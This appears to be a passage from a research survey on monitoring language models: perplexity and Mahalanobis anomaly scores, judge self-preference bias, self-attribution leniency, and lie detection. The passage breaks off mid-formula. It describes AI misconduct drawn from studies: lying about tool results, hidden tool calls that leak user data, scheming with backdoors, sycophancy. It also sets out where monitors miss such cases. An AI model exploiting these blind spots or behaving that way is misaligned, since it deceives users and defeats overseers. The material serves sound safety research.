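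Lu, Teehan and colleagues provide better evidence for using a checker from a different family, although their models gave verdicts instead of likelihoods. Gains from checking were usually largest when the checker came from a different family than the author, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Greater ability was therefore most useful when the checker and the author came from different families.

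A scorer that differs only slightly from the author model may not be enough to find its wrong answers. Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other models with copies of the author model, altering the copies' parameters with random noise. The copies sometimes improved on the author model's own consistency, but less than models from other families did. An operator with some labelled questions could measure how many errors a candidate scorer shares with the author model, which is more informative than knowing who developed them.

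The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a scorer, and Gorbett and Jana did not test scorers less accurate than the model that wrote the answers. A weaker scorer will probably assign low likelihoods to some right answers because it would have got those questions wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model marked right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong, so it underrated models more accurate than itself. It also overrated less accurate models that shared its mistakes.

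Weaker models can add some information about a stronger model's errors. Hamidieh and colleagues used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to check TriviaQA answers by Qwen2.5-32B, a substantially stronger model. Adding their disagreement to Qwen's own consistency detected errors better than Qwen's consistency alone, although both scores tended to get worse at detecting errors as the answering model got larger. In another test, a single model less than half the size of Mistral 7B also improved on Mistral's own consistency. These experiments compared answers that the weaker models generated, so they don't show whether a weaker model's likelihoods would help in the same way.

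## Flagging unsafe behaviour because it is improbable

A monitor can also score whole conversations, to look for unsafe behaviour instead of wrong answers. Guard models already do this, but they are trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and nobody can label every kind of misconduct in advance. An anomaly score needs only safe examples. It measures how much a new conversation differs from them, and the monitor flags the conversations that differ most. This method may flag harmless conversations because they are unfamiliar and miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

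### Building a test with unseen misconduct

Developers train commercial guard models on so many safety examples that outsiders can't tell which kinds of misconduct the training data leaves out, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, and a language model generated replies with a specified level of harmful intent. A judge model then rated the harm in each reply, and the researchers used the ratings to label each conversation safe or unsafe. Each guard model is a pretrained language model with an added layer that outputs a safety score.

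The seven kinds of unseen misconduct in their benchmark, MOOD (short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution), are:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a letter-substitution code, and the assistant answers it.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant lies about what its software tools did. In one conversation, a tool returns an error and the assistant announces that the user's playlist is ready.
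- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant uses a tool without telling the user. Asked whether 17 is prime, it first emails out the user's conversation log and profile data.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user lavishly, whatever the user has said.
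- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a judge model to search samples of the data for each kind's defining feature. The judge found the feature in at least 92.8% of the test conversations of every kind. In the guard model's training set, it found controlling behaviour in 7.8% of conversations and each of the others in less than 3%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training-set matches to mistakes by the judge.

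### Two anomaly scores

The first anomaly score is a conversation's perplexity under the model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on safe conversations. It covers both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

The second is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the guard model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Write $f(x)$ for the activations in the final hidden layer at the last token of conversation $x$. The distance is

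$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of these activations over safe training conversations. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each activation varies among those conversations, and how the activations vary together.

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because it divides by the usual variation. Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A conversation 5 units from the average on the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, which is unremarkable. If it is 5 units from the average on the second instead, the distance is 5, which is very unusual. Ordinary distance is 5 in both cases. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two measures on embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, and found an AUROC of 0.733 for ordinary distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

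The anomaly score also depends on the reference group. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures an input's distance to the average safe input and to the average unsafe input, and uses the smaller of the two. A familiar kind of attack therefore gets a low score, and the guard model has to detect it. Feng and colleagues measure distance only from safe conversations, so a familiar attack can also raise the score.

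They combine the guard model's score with an anomaly score by adding them:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is needed partly because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. If $\lambda$ were 0.05, a conversation at a distance of 100 would gain 2 points over one at a distance of 60. Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. This required no examples of the seven unseen kinds, which an operator would not have.

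### What the anomaly scores added

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
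| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight sets, including the familiar one. On the seven unseen kinds alone, the best combination missed about three in five conversations.

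Perplexity helped most on jailbreaks, where the prompts are strange, but also on sycophancy, where the prompts are ordinary and only the replies are odd. It did not help on the two kinds of tool deception or on insecure code. Mahalanobis distance did a little better on those three, but every method in the table caught fewer than one in ten of those cases.

An ensemble that took the most severe of five guard models' scores averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model. The scores were highly correlated, so the extra models added little, as with the votes among similar models in the previous section.

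The gains also depended on the underlying model and the threshold. With Qwen2.5 32B, perplexity raised the average over all eight sets from 36.0% to 41.4%, but with Gemma 2 27B it raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.6%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the larger Gemma poorly, because they used the same training settings for every size. With Gemma 2 9B and a stricter false positive rate of 0.5%, perplexity raised the average only from 33.7% to 36.0%. Qwen2.5 1.5B with both anomaly scores averaged 36.7%, about the same as a guard model twenty times its size without either score.

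Neither anomaly score is better on every kind of text. *AP-OOD* (2026) compared them using Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.992 for detecting tweets, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.979. On posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, perplexity had 0.651 and Mahalanobis distance 0.353. On a set of reports, perplexity had 0.483, slightly worse than guessing.

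### Why a few bad tokens disappear

Feng and colleagues looked at surprisal token by token to see why perplexity worked on flattery but failed on tool deception. Many tokens in a sycophantic reply were surprising because the flattery ran through the whole text. In one conversation about missing tools, a user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator, but very few of the tokens were surprising.

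Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, and ten of them are each 7 bits more surprising than usual. Together they add 70 bits, raising the average by only 0.14 bits per token and the perplexity by about 10%. If flattery made 200 of the 500 tokens just 2 bits more surprising, the average would rise by 0.8 bits per token and the perplexity by about 74%. The ten tokens might contain all of the misconduct, but the averages of harmless conversations probably differ by much more than 0.14 bits per token.

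Dilution explains why perplexity did not help, but on tool deception perplexity did some harm. Recall on hidden tool calls fell from 2.8% to 0.1%, or from about 42 of 1,488 conversations to one or two. Because the two scores are added, a low anomaly score can cancel a suspicious guard score if the conversation is easier to predict than the safe conversations near the threshold. Tool calls may well be easy to predict, since they have a rigid format full of repeated names and punctuation. An average over tokens also mixes predictable and open-ended contexts, the same problem that Simpson's paradox causes for authorship detectors.

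Scoring the most surprising short stretch of a conversation would avoid the dilution. Miao and Fang similarly used the worst run of ten tokens in their test for substituted models. That worked because an honest answer in their test contained almost no mismatches. A monitor that scored only the worst stretch would flag many ordinary conversations, because they contain names, typing errors and rare words.

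The Mahalanobis score uses the activations at the last token, so it needs no averaging over tokens. When Feng and colleagues instead averaged the guard model's activations over the whole conversation, recall across the eight sets fell from 44.8% to 39.3%, barely above the guard model alone. They suggest that the last token works better because the guard model is trained to separate safe from unsafe at that token, and because only that token's activations depend on the whole conversation. In their plot of a Qwen2.5 32B guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The Mahalanobis score brought the largest relative gains on the kinds of misconduct that lay far from that line. Sycophantic conversations lay close to it, so their distances were less unusual.

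More varied training data is the main alternative to an anomaly score. Feng and colleagues retrained the Gemma 2 9B guard model with six of the seven kinds of misconduct added, then tested it on the seventh. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, far more than either anomaly score achieved. Some of this gain came from overlap, since the two kinds of tool deception resemble each other. Labelling more kinds of misconduct is clearly worth doing, but it did not protect against insecure code, the kind least like the others, where recall reached only 1.9%.

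### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar text. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% |
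| Guard with Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance improved results more than any other single addition in the main test, but here it flagged nearly everything. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used for the score cut the false positive rate to 7.6%, while average recall on the eight misconduct sets stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples among tens of thousands can do this because a few extreme examples greatly increase the standard deviation in a direction in which the data hardly varied before. Suppose that one activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in English conversations, and that Swahili conversations lie 10 units away, or 100 standard deviations. If 20 of 40,000 examples are in Swahili, the standard deviation rises to about 0.24, and the same Swahili conversations are now about 41 standard deviations away. The wider tolerance also applies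 to harmful Swahili conversations, which MOOD does not include.

Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false positives once they verify that the conversations are benign. It is good evidence for one language, but even after the fix, the monitor flagged harmless Swahili at more than seven times the intended rate. An operator would also need to notice each new language, file format or dialect and collect examples of it, and someone would have to review the false alarms in the meantime.

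Ganguly and colleagues seem to report the opposite, but their test does not show how often their detector would flag a harmless prompt in Japanese or Turkish. The detector, which learns only from safe English text, had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. The safe texts in the test came from their own safe corpus, while the toxic ones came from the multilingual benchmark, so a detector that flagged everything except English would do well in 13 of the 14 languages.

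MOOD has a similar gap on authorship. Its familiar safe conversations came from the same process as the training data, and its only unfamiliar harmless set differs in language. MOOD therefore does not test how often the monitor flags another company's chatbot for harmless replies to ordinary English prompts, which an operator would need to know to monitor that chatbot.

### Predicting a larger model's reasoning

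Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read it for signs of a harmful plan, but some of the reasoning may happen only in the model's activations. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested whether likelihood could reveal these missing steps, since the text after a missing step should be harder for another model to predict.

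The researchers used reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written while solving interview-style programming problems. In the honest version, Claude only solved the problem. In the scheming version, it also had to add a backdoor so that the program would give a wrong output on a secret input. To imitate hidden reasoning, they deleted random snippets from some of the texts and had Claude remove the explicit scheming from others. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, then scored the texts.

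QwQ's average perplexity rose as the researchers deleted more snippets, and it was 20% higher on scheming texts than on honest ones. That difference is only about a quarter of a bit per token, and the scores of individual texts overlapped heavily. Perplexity was not much better than guessing at telling honest texts from those with the scheming removed, which is the most realistic case.

Part of the 20% difference may be unrelated to scheming. Even when QwQ received the programming problem, it did not receive the instruction to add a backdoor, and text that follows an instruction the scorer lacks tends to have higher perplexity. Giving QwQ the problem made little difference to the perplexities, which Ivanova and colleagues found surprising and could not explain. The reasoning may restate the problem early on, so that QwQ soon has most of the information anyway.

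A second method worked much better. QwQ wrote its own version of the next sentence, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether that version captured the sentence that actually followed. The share of successful predictions distinguished honest texts from texts with the scheming removed, with an AUROC of 0.925. As with arithmetic answers in the previous section, generating text and comparing it was more accurate than scoring but took much more computation.

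The researchers also prompted Qwen3-8B to judge whether the reasoning skipped any steps. Its answer was yes for 13% of the complete honest texts, 31% of the honest texts with a fifth of the reasoning deleted, and 52% of the complete scheming texts.

Ivanova and colleagues advise against adopting either of their methods yet. They tested one pair of models on one kind of task, and random deletions may be easier to detect than deliberate omissions by a model. They point out that measuring perplexity might take almost no extra computation where a company already uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject, because the small model already computes the probabilities. But developers often train the small model to imitate the large one, in which case it might assign a high probability to the large model's scheming.

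Using a small model to look for missing steps is also difficult because capable models may skip steps for innocent reasons. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took about 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 stronger models, gave two weak models progressively longer portions of each, and recorded how often the weak models reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked eleventh for helpfulness, though Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first.

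Although this experiment measured answers rather than perplexity, it suggests that a strong model's honest reasoning could be hard for a weak scorer to follow. A monitor that treated every leap in that reasoning as a sign of concealment would then raise false alarms.

### Reasoning that drifts from human language

Reinforcement learning may also make reasoning text harder to read. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding final answers that a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to switch between English and Chinese as it reasoned.

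Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance between a model and human language. With $h$ for the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and $p$ for the trained model's, it is

$$\mathrm{LD}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

averaged over prompts $x$. They prove that reinforcement learning of this kind sets no upper limit on drift. The proof mixes the original model with one that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to earn the reward. As the second model's share grows, the expected reward never falls and the drift grows without limit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, does have a finite limit, because moving too far from the examples would make them less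 likely.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift from human language lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so this result is less of a problem for monitoring than it sounds. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does is infinitely far from human language by this definition, even if its reasoning reads perfectly well. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers.

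Nobody has the true distribution of human language, so the researchers used a substitute in their experiments. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on arithmetic word problems, five times with each method. Three other small models then received part of the resulting reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. Fewer matching guesses counted as more drift.

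Reasoning by Llama and Gemma was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. There was almost no difference for Qwen. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems but kept writing new questions after its answer, so training mostly taught it when to stop. Sullivan and Koller conclude that this drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. They tested only three small models on one dataset, and the two that drifted were also the two that started out bad at the task, so the cause is uncertain.

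A scorer trained on human text does not necessarily assign high surprisal to drifted reasoning. Drift is $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,p)$, while the average surprisal of the model's text under a scorer $q$ contains $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Even if the scorer matches human language perfectly, the second divergence is the reverse of the first. Suppose people using the earlier three-letter language write A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so that human text has an average surprisal of 1.16 bits. If training makes a model write A almost every time, its drift grows without limit as its probabilities for B and C approach zero, but its average surprisal falls towards 0.51 bits. A model that mostly writes C, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, has a drift of only 1.18 bits but an average surprisal of 2.66 bits.

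Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning often makes a model's text more predictable, at least to the base model from which training started. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that on mathematics problems, training mainly reinforced responses to which the base model already assigned high probability, whether or not they were correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern from a much smaller perplexity test, with 16 responses per model to each of two competition problems.

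The effect can also differ within one text. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) used a base model to score 200 successful runs by an agent that searched for information before answering. Reinforcement learning had changed the agent's reasoning about search results much more than its search queries. A single average over the run would obscure this difference.

A scorer trained on human text could therefore err in either direction. If training has narrowed a model's reasoning to a few familiar patterns, harmful reasoning may score as more predictable than ordinary human writing, and a monitor that flags only high surprisal will miss it. The same monitor may constantly flag harmless reasoning if training has given the model a private shorthand.

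Fine-tuning the scorer on the model's honest reasoning might help, but probably not for long. Sullivan and Koller also had their trained models read reasoning from other training runs that differed only in the random seed. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. An operator would then have to collect new examples and reset the threshold whenever the developer retrained the model.

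## How familiarity and authorship bias a model's verdict

Instead of using likelihoods, a monitor can ask a judge model for a verdict, such as whether a text is safe, how good it is out of ten, or which of two texts is better. This works even with closed models that do not return probabilities for supplied text, and the verdict at least addresses the operator's question. But the same network produces both the likelihoods and the verdict, so the verdict may still depend on how predictable the text is. It may also depend on who appears to have written the text.

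### Judges and predictable text

Judge models often rate their own answers too highly, a tendency known as self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed that this happens because judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model.

Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Eight of the chatbots then acted as judges. For each judge, the researchers calculated

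$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.52. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other model's.

This score can be high without any bias if the judge's answers are usually better. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. Then half of the pairs in which people prefer the other answer are human mistakes. A perfect judge would disagree with people on those mistakes and get a bias score of 0.49. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of the pairs here, so human error may account for much of its score.

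To test the familiarity account, Wataoka and colleagues compared how often judges and people preferred the answer with lower perplexity. Four of the six open-weight judges favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models in a follow-up test. At a given difference in perplexity, those four judges picked an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it, so authorship seemed to matter only because it lowered perplexity. They could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity.

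If this account is right, a monitor based on verdicts will be too lenient with harmful text from its own model family, which it predicts easily. It will also be too harsh on sound text in an unfamiliar style, such as a correct answer in a regional dialect or the shorthand of another company's reasoning model. A perplexity threshold makes much the same errors, but an operator relying on verdicts would have no perplexity to examine.

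### Separating bias from better answers

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate bias from quality by comparing each judge's verdicts with "gold" judgments from a panel of three unrelated models. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer minus the share in which the panel picks that judge's answer.

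Using the panel rather than the other model as the reference can change the conclusion about bias. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, which suggests that Qwen slightly favored its own. But the panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated them. The panel is an imperfect reference, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test comparisons.

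Chen and colleagues found much less bias in larger models. Against answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B but 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a very weak judge can get a high score by guessing. If its answers are better in 8% of comparisons and it picks at random, it will still choose them 50% of the time, for a DBG score of 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference answer, according to the panel or an objective check. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer and asked the judge to compare again. With $s(a, r)$ as the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over reference $r$, their measure of self-preference is

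$$\Delta = s(a_{\text{own}}, r) - s(a_{\text{other}}, r)$$

A judge that is merely guessing treats both losing answers alike, so $\Delta$ is zero. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 models on general requests, using the data from Chen and colleagues' study:

| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
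| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was guessing. The larger models voted for their own losing answers less often, but a larger share of those votes was specific to their own answers. Across all the experiments Roytburg and colleagues repeated, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. They acknowledge that two losing answers can differ in quality, so a stronger judge's losing answer might still deserve more votes than the substitute, but matching the substitutes more closely gave similar results.

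There is also evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. They measured bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available votes, while the other three gave them 42.1% on average. Every family's share was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher with its own judge than with the others. The judges also had a more basic problem, since swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

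Objective criteria do not remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked language models whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual test results. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and Qwen3 235B showed no such bias.

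GPT-5 was the best programmer in the group, so its mistakes were probably harder to spot. But even on tests that both its program and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program about 5.5 times as often as Claude's. This could be favouritism, but a model that misinterpreted the problem when writing its program may also misinterpret it when judging.

### Preferences that perplexity does not explain

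Familiarity appears to partly explain self-preference. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. After adjusting for answer quality, style and length, the researchers found that also adjusting for likelihood shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. They warn that this does not show that familiarity causes the preference, because the same training could make a judge both better at predicting a style and more likely to prefer it.

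Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar perplexity. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity under each judge, open-weight judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own programs as other programs. On medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.03. Few of the judges' own texts fell in the other three quarters, so the estimates there are unreliable.

A judge's recognition of its own work was more informative. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not recognise. Models may recognise their own text partly by its low perplexity, so familiarity and recognition are hard to separate.

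In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question with one right and one wrong answer, and the two answers were sometimes in different languages. Despite instructions to ignore the language of the answers, most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. Familiarity is one possible explanation, because English is the most common language in most training data.

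To check, the researchers measured each answer's perplexity under the judge. They first put both answers into the judge's usual phrasing, then scored only the words that carried the answer, so that an odd opening phrase would not affect the result. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, the correlation between the perplexity difference and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

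They then fitted two statistical models to the judge's preference $y$ for one answer over the other:

$$y = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\Delta\text{ppl} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{ppl} + \gamma_{\text{language}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{ppl}$ is the difference in log-perplexity and $\gamma_{\text{language}}$ is an adjustment for each pair of languages. If language affected the judge's choice only through perplexity, the adjustment would add nothing. It added most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Even so, at the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Zhou and colleagues say their perplexity measurements are noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is.

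An operator therefore cannot correct a judge's verdicts just by adjusting for perplexity. A judge can be unfair to Yoruba speakers even when their text is no harder for it to predict than other people's.

The apparent author can change a verdict even when the text stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose sets of story ideas from a fixed list, then rate the sets on a scale from 1 to 7. The models did not write the ideas, so the prose style could not reveal which model had chosen them. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same ratings. But labelling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of another language model raised its rating by an average of 0.43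 points, regardless of which model had chosen it.

Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that familiarity causes the bias. The result does show that familiarity cannot be the only cause, because the labels changed while the sets stayed the same. But the unlabelled test is weak evidence about ordinary text, because it removed the familiar wording that is supposed to produce the bias.

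### Rating an action the model appears to have taken

A monitor may be the same model as the agent it monitors. A coding agent can review its own changes before submitting them, and an assistant can rate the risk of an action it is about to take. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether such a model becomes more lenient when the conversation implies that it took the action. They compared ratings of the same action in different prompt formats. For a patch, which is a proposed change to a program, the formats were:

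- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears in the assistant's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the user pastes the patch into a new conversation and asks for a rating. This is the baseline.

Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tested on tasks including programming, handling email and using a computer. All of them were more lenient in at least some settings when the format implied that the action was their own.

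In the code-correctness test, models wrote patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests showed which ones worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated a patch in the same turn as writing it, and to 0.92 when it had written the patch in the previous turn. The bias raised its ratings of failing patches, which a monitor most needs to catch, more than its ratings of working ones.

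The effect could also be large on safety tasks. The researchers planted comments in code that tricked models into writing insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve those patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the format implied that it had written the patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it appeared to have leaked the document itself. More reasoning before the rating did not consistently help.

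Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch made little difference to its ratings. Each model's average ratings under different stated authors were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. The labels used by Chae and colleagues also moved ratings by less than half a point, though on a shorter scale, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Both effects are small compared with some of the shifts that Khullar and colleagues produced by placing an action in the assistant's turn.

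### Off-policy tests and on-policy use

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples because the examples are reusable and already labelled. People or other models wrote most of these examples, so the test is off-policy for the monitor. A developer can still use the previous-turn format by inserting an example as the assistant's reply, but this falsely implies that the monitor wrote it.

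Under those conditions, the bias often disappears. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches in both self-attributing formats. This comparison changes both the monitor and its relation to the author, but GPT-5 also reached 0.99 on these patches in a fresh context, so it was capable of judging them. Across many combinations of monitor and author, the bias was concentrated where the two were the same model. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own actions, but have not identified how.

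Suppose a developer tests a model on failing patches it did not write. Its ratings form a bell curve with an average of 3 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A rule that flags anything below 5 catches 91% of the failing patches. The developer then has the model review its own work, and its average rating for failing patches rises to 4.5. The same rule now catches only 63%. If ratings of working patches stay the same, so does the false positive rate, and a developer who tracks only false positives will not notice the change.

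Likelihood scores are harder to trust on off-policy text, which comes from another source, but a model's verdict on another model's text is often more accurate than its verdict on its own. A monitor tested off-policy may therefore be less accurate when used on-policy, where it judges its own text. Off-policy tests sometimes reveal the bias too, because in some computer-use scenarios models also became more lenient about actions they had not generated.

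The simplest remedy is to copy the transcript into a fresh context before asking for a verdict. Asking a follow-up question in the original conversation takes less computation, because the program can reuse what it has already computed, but it may make the monitor worse. For lie detection, an operator can similarly ask about the speaker in the third person.

Some forms of self-preference persist in a fresh context. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study rated programs outside the conversations that produced them, and GPT-5 still passed far too many of its own failing programs. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced GPT-5's ratio from 20 to about 4. Changing the wording of the task can also help. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by having judges compare answers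 on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. Choosing a more capable judge was less dependable, since the stronger of the 20 models they studied were often no less biased.

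## Lie detectors built on log-probabilities and activations

A false statement is a lie only if its author knows it is false. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines lying in a way a program can check. A model's wrong answer counts as a lie if the same model answers the question correctly under an ordinary prompt, and as a mistake if it gets the question wrong then too. A lie and a mistake can have identical wording, so neither the likelihood of the answer nor a judge's verdict on it can reliably separate them. Lie detectors therefore use evidence from the model that wrote the answer, either its replies to further questions or its activations.

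### Asking unrelated questions

The obvious method is to ask the model whether it just lied, but GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked. They instead used 48 fixed yes/no questions that do not depend on the suspected lie, on the theory that a model answers them differently after lying. Half concern lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten concern simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 are ambiguous or nonsensical, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The detector has four steps:

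1. Add one of the questions to the conversation, straight after the suspected lie.
2. Record the log-probabilities that the author model gives to "yes" and "no".
3. Return the conversation to its earlier state and repeat with the next question.
4. Combine the 48 results into a probability that the answer was a lie.

For question $e_j$ after conversation $c$, the result is the difference

$$z_j = \log p(\text{yes} \mid c, e_j) - \log p(\text{no} \mid c, e_j)$$

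and the last step is a logistic regression:

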